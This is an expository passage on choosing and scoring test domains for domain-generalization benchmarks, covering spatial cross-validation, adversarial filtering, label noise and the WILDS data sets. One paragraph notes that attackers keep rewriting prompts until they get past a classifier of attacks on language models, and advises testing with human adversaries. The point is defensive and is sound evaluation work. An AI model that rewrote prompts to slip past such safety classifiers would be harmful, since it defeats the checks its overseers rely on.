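Domain generalization researchers can rarely check such estimates against the truth, because nobody has data from every hospital. Ecologists can sometimes make this check. They train models on measurements from scattered places and predict quantities such as forest biomass across a whole region. Because neighbouring places resemble each other, many ecologists worry that randomly chosen test points lie too close to training points and make the predicted map look more accurate than it is. They prefer spatial cross-validation, which keeps test points away from training points.

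A model can score much higher under random cross-validation than under spatial cross-validation. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a global map of nematode abundance whose R², the share of variation the model explains, was 0.46 under the random method and 0.19 under the spatial one.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon basin that already had a complete biomass map. They treated that map as the truth and repeated the following steps 500 times for each way of placing the points.

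1. Choose 500 points on the map, spread either evenly, at random or in clusters.
2. Train a model to predict biomass at these points from 28 variables, including climate and soil.
3. Estimate the model's error with random cross-validation and with two spatial methods. One holds out whole blocks of the region, and the other ignores all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point.
4. Estimate the error again from 500 separate points drawn at random from the whole region.
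5. Compare each estimate with the model's actual error over the whole map.

The separate random sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and the 350-kilometre rule did so severely in every case. Wadoux and colleagues explain that spatial methods test the model only at places far from its training data, whereas much of the real map is close to that data.

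Several of the same researchers later studied clustered samples in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, that study and other later simulations support the result that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data and spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic unless the clustering is strong.

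Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation and added two situations, moderately clustered points and prediction for an entirely new region. In each situation, they measured the distance from places on the map to the nearest training point, then did the same for the test points in each kind of split. The distances in random splits matched those on the map only when the training points were randomly spread. Spatial blocks put the test points too far from the training points in every situation except the new region. They propose choosing a split whose distances match those on the map.

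Matching a test set to the places where a model will be used requires knowing those places. A mapmaker knows the region, but the designer of a hospital benchmark seldom knows which hospitals will adopt a model. Also, a distant test set that is too pessimistic about the average error over the whole map may still estimate the error in its remote corners quite well, and someone who relies on the map there would want that estimate.

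The Amazon and language results differ because the original data covered the intended use better in the Amazon. Randomly spread training points there covered the whole area of use, so a distant test set exaggerated the difficulty. The new language samples came from outside the data that Søgaard and colleagues split, for example from another news agency or a later year. On four of the seven language tasks, even adversarial splits, which test on a deliberately dissimilar part of the data, were too optimistic about performance on the new sample.

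### How many random domains it takes to find a hard one

Even if all four premises hold, a random draw can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a share p of all domains is hard for the model. The probability that k independently drawn test domains include at least one hard domain is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of hard domains | 1 test domain | 4 test domains | 48 test domains | Test domains needed for a 95% chance |
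|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 91.5% | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 34.4% | 99.4% | 29 |
| 20% | 20% | 59.0% | over 99.9% | 14 |

If a failure affects a fraction p of domains, a random test set needs about 3/p domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected domain. Many benchmarks have only four to six domains in all, so they will usually contain no example of a failure that affects one domain in twenty. iWildCam's random split has 48 test domains, each a different camera, so it has a good chance of including one.

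If the reversed domain has a probability of 5%, the colour classifier has a higher expected accuracy than the shape classifier and should win on the mean. With four random test domains, 81.5% of draws contain no reversed domain. Colour wins in these draws with an average measured accuracy of 85%, and the results don't show that it fails almost completely in reversed domains. In the other 18.5%, at least one test domain is reversed, so colour falls to 70% or lower and shape wins with its constant 75%, which is the wrong result by the benchmark's own criterion.

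More test domains make the mean more accurate, but they also reduce the effect of each failure on it. One reversed domain among 48 lowers the colour classifier's average by only about 1.6 points. To detect such failures, a designer has to look at the individual scores as well as the mean.

The table assumes independent draws, but real domains often come in groups. Suppose 48 cameras are in 12 groups of four, and the cameras in each group are either all hard or all easy. The chance of including at least one hard camera falls from 91.5% to 46%, because the benchmark has only 12 independent draws.

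In a small collection, the random draw also decides what the model can learn. If one of 20 hospitals is unusual and the designer holds out four at random, the unusual one has a 20% chance of being in the test set. Otherwise the model trains on it, and the benchmark doesn't measure how a model would do on such a hospital without having seen it.

### Domains from outside the pool

All these calculations apply only to domains like those the designer collected. A random draw from a pool of hospitals gives an unbiased estimate for that pool. If the pool contains only large teaching hospitals, drawing more of them won't measure how well the model works in a rural clinic.

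Suppose a share s of the domains where people use the model lies outside the pool. The overall risk is then

(1 − s) × risk inside the pool + s × risk outside it.

If the error rate inside the pool is exactly 10% and 20% of cases come from outside it, the overall error rate could still be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Narrowing that range requires data from outside the pool or an assumption about how the domains there differ. Søgaard and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include several independently collected test sets. Where that isn't feasible, they prefer several biased splits to several random ones.

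Public datasets of attacks on language models are a pool of this kind. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset at a time understates the drop in real use if the datasets were built the same way, and may overstate or understate it if they don't resemble real traffic. Attackers can also keep rewriting a prompt until it gets past the classifier, so their prompts aren't random draws from any distribution that a designer could have sampled beforehand. Fomin therefore advises combining held-out datasets with tests in which people try to defeat the classifier.

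## Arguments for and against holding out the hardest domains

A small random set of test domains will usually miss a rare failure. A designer who wants to see such failures can instead search the collection for its hardest domains and hold those out. But "hardest" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different held-out domains.

### What makes a domain hard

Designers have used at least four criteria:

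- Difference in appearance. The held-out domain is the one whose inputs look least like the training data, as with the visually distinct hospital on which Koh and colleagues test their tumour classifier.
- Errors of a reference model. The designer trains a model, measures its error in each domain and holds out the domain with the highest error.
- A reversed correlation. The held-out domain is one where a shortcut that works in training fails, such as the 10% domain of Colored MNIST.
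- Extreme metadata. The held-out domain is the latest year, the most remote region or the longest sentences.

On Colored MNIST these criteria give different results. About half the digits are red in every domain, so the three domains look much alike, and a measure of visual distance is unlikely to single out the one where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. That domain is easy to identify from the errors of a colour classifier, but not from those of a shape classifier, which has a 25% error rate in every domain.

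Swapping the training and test domains can also change how hard the test is, but it leaves most measures of the distance between them unchanged. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, sorted pairs of sentences by how probable the language model GPT-2 considered them. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier scored 91.0% on random splits. It scored 82.6% when it was trained on the more probable pairs and tested on the less probable ones, and 96.7% when the two were swapped.

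A domain that looks very hard with one training recipe can look easy with another, because errors depend on how the reference model was built. In a later benchmark on the WILDS tumour data, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 94.7% on the held-out hospital, compared with 70.3% for Koh and colleagues' classifier, though the two experiments may also differ in other ways.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

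The later benchmark, *OoD-Bench* by Ye, Li and colleagues, divides the differences between training and test data into two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as pencil strokes when a model trains on photographs and is tested on sketches. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label in each, such as colour in Colored MNIST.

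Let z be a feature that doesn't itself determine the label y, and let p and q be its probability densities in the training and test data. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over T, with the sum running over the labels y.

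Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either data set. If half the digits are red in both data sets, the diversity shift for colour alone is zero. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of training images and a fraction *b* of test images, the correlation shift is |*a* − *b*|. It is 0.75 when a model trains on an equal mix of the 90% and 80% domains and is tested on the 10% domain.

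With real images nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues estimate both shifts as follows.

1. Train a network to guess whether an example comes from the training or the test data, given the example and its label.
2. Take the features that the network has learned and estimate how densely each data set covers their possible values.
3. Assign values that are almost absent from one data set to S and the rest to T.
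4. Approximate the two integrals from a random sample of values.

The network needs the label because the colour of a digit helps identify its domain only in combination with the label. Ye and colleagues checked the method on versions of Colored MNIST where, if colour is the only such feature, the correlation shift should be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0, which are in the right order but somewhat low. Two general measures of distance between distributions barely changed across these versions. The method requires labelled test data, which a benchmark designer has but a hospital considering a new model may not.

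Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 specialized methods on four data sets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each data set where its accuracy was above ERM's margin of error and lost a point for each where it was below. The table shows every method that scored higher than ERM on either group.

| Method | What it does | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
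|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the features the model relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Makes feature distributions similar across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | Penalizes unequal risks across training domains | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the training domain with the highest loss | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both groups, so holding out the most unusual-looking domain may favour different methods from holding out a domain with a reversed correlation.

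The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin, especially for correlation shift. VREx and GroupDRO each earned their point on Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO scored 32.5% and ERM 29.9%, both worse than random guessing. On the other two data sets in that group, one of celebrity faces and one of animals and vehicles, no method did much better than ERM. In *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) later combined RSC with extra training on high-loss examples. Their method, W2D, scored +3 and +1, but they acknowledge that its gains on faces and on animals and vehicles were not statistically significant.

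Ye and colleagues point out that the size of a shift doesn't measure difficulty either. Diversity shift dominates both the tumour data and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs, yet ERM scored 94.7% on the tumour data and 42.6% on Terra Incognita.

### The case for hard domains

The argument for holding out the hardest domains has three premises:

1. Failures in some domains are so costly that good results elsewhere can't make up for them.
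2. Easy domains don't separate good algorithms from bad ones.
3. A model that passes a hard test gives more assurance than one that passes an easy test.

Average accuracy can rise without any improvement on the domain where the model fails. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports an example on Colored MNIST, where a method called ARM had a mean accuracy of 55.6%, against 51.5% for ERM. Most of the gain came from the 90% domain, where ARM scored 81.9% and ERM 71.8%. On the reversed domain, both scored about 10%.

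Harmful failures are a good reason to look at the worst domain, but a useless model can have a high worst-domain score. Random guessing has a worst-domain accuracy of 50% on Colored MNIST, 40 points above ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, TCRI, had the best worst-domain accuracy in their comparison, but its two versions reached only 50.6% and 53.0%.

Salaudeen and Koyejo saw a similar result on a version of PACS rebuilt so that the link between drawing style and label reverses from one domain to another. One version of TCRI scored between 62.3% and 65.0% on all three domains, while ERM scored 31.2%, 42.8% and 97.6%. When they chose models with test-domain data, IRM and this version of TCRI both scored 62.8% on one domain, with almost no variation between runs. That could happen if both methods gave every image the same label. A worst-domain score therefore needs to be compared with the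 score from giving every image the same label, and it helps to report performance on the easy domains too.

The premise about separating algorithms also has some support. On the tumour data, 15 of Ye and colleagues' 16 methods scored between 93.5% and 95.5%, which makes them hard to rank. Small differences between highly accurate models also take more test examples to detect. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes 5% of the errors, and so does one from 98% to 98.1%. Detecting the second takes about 12 times as many test examples as detecting the first, by the usual sample-size formula. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, put the factor at about a hundred.

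Very hard domains can also fail to separate algorithms. When Salaudeen and Koyejo chose models with data from the training domains, all six established methods they tested scored between 10.0% and 10.2% on the reversed domain. Ye and colleagues found scores from 24.5% to 60.2% there, but they chose models with data from the test domain. *BenchBench* (2026), which studies automatically generated tests, treats hard questions as most informative when they are valid and distinguish between models.

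Good performance on the hardest domain gives assurance about the others only if domains have the same order of difficulty for every model. A classifier that follows the rule "red means 0" is right 90% of the time on the reversed domain, above the 75% that the shape classifier can reach, but only 10% and 20% on the other two. A benchmark that held out only the reversed domain would rank this classifier first.

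### Noisy, unsolvable or merely unlucky

A domain can also have a high measured error because its labels are wrong. In a task with two labels, suppose a model has a true error rate r and a share n of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The measured error is then

r + n(1 − 2r).

A designer who holds out the hospital with the highest measured error may pick one where the model actually works better, because wrong labels can raise measured error. For example, a model might have a true error rate of 20% at one hospital, where 2% of the labels are wrong, and 10% at another, where 20% of the labels are wrong. Its measured error would be 21.2% at the first and 26% at the second, so the designer would hold out the second.

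Audits of difficult question sets suggest that this effect can be very large. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which a grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol as wrong. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of these 152 failures to the model. The other 148 involved flawed questions, wrong reference answers or grading mistakes. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers corrected the grading and cut the set from 202 questions to 116.

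*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

These audits concern single questions, and a whole hospital will rarely have such a high share of bad labels. But selecting the hardest domains carries the same risk, because any search for high measured error also finds errors in the measurement. One check is to train a model on the hard domain's own data, as WILDS does for some data sets, and see whether it does well there.

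Even with perfect labels, the training data may not contain what a model needs to solve the hard domain, as Godbole and Jia acknowledge about their own splits. The original Colored MNIST does provide a clue, because colour's agreement with the label differs between the two training domains while shape's stays the same. A method designed to find stable relations could therefore rely on shape. A single training domain would not provide this clue.

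#### Changing the training domains

Salaudeen and Koyejo tested how much the training domains matter by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. In the new domain, colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in one experiment ("+70%") and 20% of the time in another ("−80%"). The table shows accuracy on the original reversed domain ("−90%") for models trained on all the other domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo chose models using held-out data from the test domain, so model selection was not an obstacle.

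| Training domains | Mean agreement of colour | Lowest agreement of colour | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90%, +80% | 85% | 80% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| +90%, +80%, +70% | 80% | 70% | 16.3% | 36.4% | 43.8% | 19.5% |
| +90%, +80%, −80% | 63% | 20% | 52.6% | 71.4% | 51.7% | 59.4% |

Comparing colour's agreement with shape's constant 75% explains much of the table. ERM should rely on colour as long as colour's mean agreement is above 75%, as in the first two rows. GroupDRO concentrates on the worst training domain, so it should stop relying on colour once colour's lowest agreement falls below 75%. That happens in the second row, where GroupDRO improved by ten points and ERM fell by ten. In the third row, both should rely on shape, and both did much better.

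This doesn't explain why ERM and VREx fell so far when the +70% domain was added. Salaudeen and Koyejo ran only three trials, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

The added domain also changed the ranking of the eight methods tested. On the reversed domain, GroupDRO ranked seventh when trained on the original domains and first when the −80% domain was added. IRM fell from third to last. A score on a hard domain is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing which domains the model trained on.

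Benchmark designers therefore face a dilemma. If the training domains have only positive correlations, most methods fail and the test may be unreasonable. Including the −80% domain in training makes the test fair, but the test then no longer measures how a model copes with a reversal it has never seen. The mean over held-out domains doesn't show whether training included a reversed correlation. With each of the four domains held out in turn, ERM averaged 59.3% in the +70% experiment and 60.6% in the −80% experiment, while its lowest scores were 16.3% and 52.6%.

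Results on a single extreme domain are also less stable. In the +70% experiment, five of the eight methods varied more between runs on the reversed domain than on any other. VREx's margin of error there was 5.5 points, compared with at most 1.3 elsewhere. More runs would reduce this variation, but only testing on several domains with the same kind of shift can show whether a low score reflects a general weakness or some peculiarity of that domain.

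### Tests made from one model's mistakes

Using a reference model's errors to identify hard examples is convenient, but it makes the test unfair to that model. Suppose three models each answer 80% of examples correctly, and a designer keeps only the examples that the first one gets wrong. The first model scores 0% on these. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, it still scores 80%. If the third model is similar to the first and shares half of its errors, it scores 50%.

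Language researchers have debated this problem as adversarial filtering, which means building a test set from examples that one or more existing models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that choosing such examples is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main worry is that it rewards a new model for making different errors from the model used for filtering, even if it doesn't make fewer, because the test set leaves out the examples that would reveal the new errors. Filtering can also remove every test of a skill that the task requires, if the model used for filtering has already mastered it.

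Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 reference models and four language data sets. They used a filtering procedure called AFLite, adapted so that it removes test examples without training on them:

1. Train the reference model on a small part of the training data and use it to convert every example into a list of features.
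2. Train many simple classifiers on these features, each on a different random subset of the training data.
3. Remove the test examples that most of the simple classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few further training examples.

Stronger reference models produced harder test sets for nearly all the models. On MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%. Guessing gives about 33%.

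The penalty was largest for the reference model itself. When Phang and colleagues filtered the data with a model and then tested a fully trained version of the same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Rankings also varied with the choice of reference model, even without this overlap. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may partly be noise, because when every model performs close to chance, a few examples can change the ranking.

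Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, and that this tendency grew with stronger reference models. Such examples may be truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest combining several reference models, which could spread the penalty more evenly but wouldn't resolve the disputed labels.

Godbole and Jia responded with a criterion that doesn't use errors on the task. They put the examples to which GPT-2 assigns the lowest probability in the test set and train on the rest. To check whether this is unfair to GPT-2, they compared it with another model, T5, on a task that turns questions into database queries. GPT-2 trailed T5 by 9.3 points on random splits and by 8.8 to 11.4 points on the four splits made using its probabilities, so the method added little or no penalty. Human accuracy on sentence pairs fell by at most 5.1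 points, compared with a fall from 88% to 78% in an earlier study of adversarial filtering, so the low-probability examples seem less affected by bad or ambiguous labels.

Comparing models with people is another way to check a difficult test. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) scores question sets by whether they are harder for models than for people and whether they distinguish between levels of skill. Of the four sets it compared, one, Bamboogle, was easier for models than for people.

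A test written by a model may instead favour related models. *AutoBencher* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate questions and found no sign of this, since models from the competing Claude 3 family often scored best. It still suggests combining questions from several models.

Most of this evidence concerns individual examples. A designer who holds out a whole hospital keeps the cases that the reference model gets right there, so the penalty is smaller but doesn't disappear. For example, if accuracy across ten hospitals is normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the reference model scores about 72% on average at its own worst hospital. An equally good model averages 80% there if its strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to the reference model's, and about 76% if the two models' accuracies have a correlation of 0.5.

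Bowman and Dahl object to letting current models' errors decide what goes into the test. They want benchmarks to measure a task within a specified domain, using many varied, carefully labelled test examples. Their criticism is therefore not an argument against testing on new hospitals.

### Tuning to a known reversal

Choosing a hard domain by its correlation avoids dependence on a reference model, but once researchers know which correlation reverses, they can design methods around it. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of W2D for Colored MNIST:

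1. Train a classifier for a few epochs, so that it learns mainly the easy cue, colour.
2. Freeze this classifier and use it to find the training examples with the highest loss. These are mostly examples where colour disagrees with the label.
3. Train a second classifier on those examples.

Colour usually points to the wrong label in the selected examples, as it does in the reversed test domain. With models chosen on data from the training domains, the change raised mean accuracy over the three held-out domains from 51.9% to 70.8%, compared with 51.5% for ERM. Huang and colleagues present this as a reason to reconsider how researchers use Colored MNIST, because the gain depends on a special property of the data set. In a data set where the shortcut stays reliable, concentrating on its exceptions could make a model worse.

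As a remedy, they propose the ten-domain average mentioned earlier, with domains labelled ±90%, ±70%, ±50%, ±30% and ±10%. If −30% means that colour is wrong 30% of the time, it is the same as +70%, and the ten labels describe five levels of agreement, each counted twice.

| Rule | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red means 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
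| Red means 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Neither colour rule has an advantage on this average, so a method can't improve its score by guessing the direction of the correlation. The individual scores also show how quickly a model's performance drops as the correlation weakens, which a single reversed domain can't reveal. But the choice of equal weights gives reversals far more influence than they would have in a population where they are rare.

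Averaging also doesn't stop researchers from using their knowledge that colour is the misleading feature. Converting the images to grey before training, as Arjovsky and colleagues did for their comparison network, removes the problem at every level of agreement between colour and label. But with tissue from a new hospital, nobody knows in advance which feature to remove.

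## How WILDS chooses and scores its test domains

Koh and colleagues chose the test domains for the ten WILDS data sets using both random draws and deliberately hard choices. Working with specialists in each field, they looked for shifts that occur in practice and cause a large drop in performance. They also wanted training data varied enough to give a model some chance of handling the shift. The table shows their choices.

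| Data set and task | Domains | Test domains | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | 323 cameras | 48 cameras, at random | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue images | 5 hospitals | The hospital with the most visually distinctive images | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells under a microscope | 51 experimental batches | 14 batches with roughly the same mix of cell types as in training | Average accuracy |
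| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | 120,084 core structures | The 43,793 rarest structures, with one molecule each | Average precision over 128 laboratory tests |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field photographs | 47 photo sessions | 21 sessions in Australia and North America, after training in Europe | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | 16 groups (8 identities mentioned, toxic or not) | The same 16 groups, on other articles drawn at random | Accuracy in the worst group |
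| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Years and 5 world regions | The latest years, in all five regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap: wealth of places in satellite images | 23 African countries, urban and rural | 4 or 5 countries at random, repeated in five folds | Correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas |
| Amazon: star ratings of product reviews | Reviewers | Other reviewers, at random | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
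| Py150: next word in program code | 8,421 code repositories | 2,471 repositories, at random | Accuracy on class and method names |

WILDS chooses test domains at random in iWildCam, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150. In Camelyon17, OGB-MolPCBA, GlobalWheat and FMoW, it chooses an extreme, such as the latest years or other continents. Most of these choices imitate how people will use the model. For example, conservationists keep installing new cameras, and a satellite model trained on past images has to work on future ones. The choice in Camelyon17 is harder to defend. Testing on a new hospital is realistic, but WILDS tests on the most unusual of the five hospitals, and there is no reason to expect the next one to be that unusual.

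### Averages for new domains, minimums for known groups

The scores follow a loose principle. Koh and colleagues typically aim for low average error when the test domains are absent from training, and for low maximum error when the test domains also occur in training. If qₑ is domain e's share of the test data, the two targets are

Σ qₑ Rₑ(f), summed over domains not seen in training,

max Rₑ(f), over domains seen in training.

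The shares qₑ vary widely in iWildCam, where each camera supplies between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194, so accuracy on the pooled images mostly reflects the busiest cameras. The official score, macro F1, addresses imbalance between species instead. It averages the F1 score for each species, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, so that rare species count as much as common ones. GroupDRO had higher pooled accuracy than ERM (72.7% versus 71.6%) but lower macro F1 (23.9 versus 31.0). Neither score measures how much performance varies between cameras.

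On CivilComments, the only WILDS dataset with pure subpopulation shift, ERM had the highest average accuracy (92.2%) but the lowest worst-group accuracy (56.0%). GroupDRO scored 89.9% on average and 70.0% on the worst group. A simpler method, training with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, achieved most of that gain, raising worst-group accuracy to 69.2%.

FMoW combines the two targets. It tests models on later years than those in the training data but in the same regions, so the official score is the accuracy in the worst region during those later years. The table shows ERM's accuracy on new places in each region.

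| Region | 2002–2013 (training years) | 2016 onwards (test years) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Accuracy in Africa fell by almost 37 points, but the average fell by less than 7, partly because few of the images show Africa. Africa was also one of the two easiest regions in the training years. Based on those years, the hardest region would have appeared to be Europe or Asia, where accuracy later fell by only about three points. Oceania also has few images, but accuracy fell much less there, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the drop in Africa. Koh and colleagues suspect that Africa's different mix of land uses explains part of it.

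In PovertyMap, a model can score well over all places while doing poorly within urban and rural areas separately. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth in unseen countries was 0.78 overall, but 0.59 within urban areas and 0.46 within rural ones. Urban areas are generally richer, so a model can achieve much of the overall correlation just by distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. PovertyMap is also the only one of the ten datasets for which the designers repeated the draw of test domains. Its margins of error therefore include variation in which countries were drawn, while those of the other nine cover only the randomness of training.

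RxRx1 also has known groups, but WILDS scores it by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Its images show four types of human cell, and each batch contains only one type. The rarest, U2OS, makes up 3 of the 33 training batches and 1 of the 14 test batches, and models do worse on it. Koh and colleagues chose the average because they thought it unreasonable to expect good performance on U2OS from so few training batches. A worst-group score would also depend on a single test batch, making it impossible to tell whether a low score came from the cell type or from something peculiar to that batch.

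The average has a drawback of its own, because it depends on the mix of cell types. ERM scored 29.9% on the test batches but only 19.4% on the validation batches, one in four of which contains U2OS cells. (Both scores are far above chance, as there are 1,139 possible answers.)

#### The tenth percentile on Amazon

Amazon is an exception to this principle. Its test reviewers are absent from training, but its official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, not the average. ERM classified 71.9% of reviews correctly overall, but its accuracy on individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100% and was 53.8% at the 10th percentile.

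Some of this spread is chance, since each reviewer supplies only 75 test reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would be 65.4%, or 6.5 points below the average, even if every reviewer were equally hard. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so removing the chance variation shrinks the 18-point gap by much less than 6.5 points. If the model's true accuracies across reviewers are roughly normally distributed, the 10th percentile rises only to about 55%, which means most of the spread reflects real differences between reviewers.

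The small number of reviews per reviewer limits how precisely the score can compare methods. One review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. ERM, GroupDRO, CORAL and IRM all scored between 52.4% and 53.8%, a difference of about one review out of 75.

The spread also has little to do with the reviewers being new. The 10th percentile was 57.3% for reviewers seen in training, only 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers. The summary table in the WILDS paper nevertheless lists the 18-point difference between the average and the 10th percentile as Amazon's gap between ID and OOD performance. That figure isn't comparable to iWildCam's gap, which does come from moving to new cameras.

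### One distinctive hospital

Camelyon17 shows how much can depend on a single held-out domain. It has ten tissue slides from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 small images. Three hospitals are used for training, a fourth for validation and the fifth, whose images look distinctive, for testing. Koh and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation over the ten runs is in brackets.

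| Source of the images | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (new images) | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

ERM's accuracy differs by almost 15 points between the validation and test hospitals, although no model trained on images from either. The measured drop in accuracy from moving to a new hospital would be about 8 points using only the validation hospital and about 23 using only the test hospital.

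CORAL was 1.3 points ahead of ERM at the validation hospital and 10.8 points behind at the test hospital. The lead could easily be luck, since its standard error over ten runs is about 1.1 points. The deficit has a standard error of about 3.2 points and is probably real for the test hospital. ERM was clearly better at one hospital and roughly equal at the other, which is weaker evidence against CORAL than the official score alone.

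However, the validation hospital is not a fair second test, because Koh and colleagues used it for model selection, which makes scores there somewhat too high. CORAL and IRM may have benefited more than ERM, because each has an extra setting, its penalty weight, that was also tuned on that hospital.

When Koh and colleagues chose ERM models by their accuracy at the training hospitals instead of the validation hospital, the models scored 98.7% at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital. The gap grew from 23 points to 33, although the data and training method were the same.

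A standard deviation of 6.4 points means that two ERM runs that differ only in seed will be about 7 points apart on average at the test hospital. If the scores are normally distributed, a researcher who trained ERM and CORAL once each would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding CORAL ahead. WILDS therefore specifies ten runs on Camelyon17 and only three on most other data sets. More runs make the estimate for this hospital more precise but provide no information about a sixth hospital. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that testing on a single new hospital may not be enough.

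This hospital is hard partly because laboratories differ in how they stain tissue with dyes, which is the main source of variation between the hospitals. Randomly changing the colours of training images closed the gap on a similar data set made from the same slides. WILDS therefore ranks methods that use colour changes or pretrained networks separately from general-purpose training methods. Otherwise, a method could do well mainly because its designer knew about the staining differences.

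### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test domain

A drop from 93% to 70% need not come entirely from the change of hospital. The images from the test hospital might simply be harder to classify, even for a model that had trained on them. The ideal check would be to train a second model on the test hospital alone, with as much data as the first model had. None of the WILDS data sets has enough data from its test domains for that. Koh and colleagues use a cheaper version, which they call a mixed-to-test comparison:

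1. Move some of the data from the test domains into the training set, usually in place of an equal amount of the original training data.
2. Train a new model on this mixture.
3. Test it on the remaining data from the test domains.
4. Compare its score with that of the official model, which has never seen those domains.

Both models are tested on images from the same domains, so the difficulty of the images can't explain a difference between them. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into training. Accuracy on the other nine slides was 82.9% with the extra slide and 71.0% without it, so at least half of the drop in accuracy comes from having no training slides from that hospital. The remaining 10 points may be due to harder images, or one slide may be too little to learn from.

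The next table gives ERM's results on the five data sets that have this kind of comparison. The FMoW score is for the worst region, and the PovertyMap score is for the worse of urban and rural areas.

| Data set | A: official model, training domains | B: mixed model, test domains | C: official model, test domains | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 93.2% | 82.9% | 71.0% | 22.2 | 11.9 |
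| GlobalWheat | 77.1% | 63.3% | 49.6% | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 58.3% | 48.6% | 32.3% | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9% | 39.8% | 29.9% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

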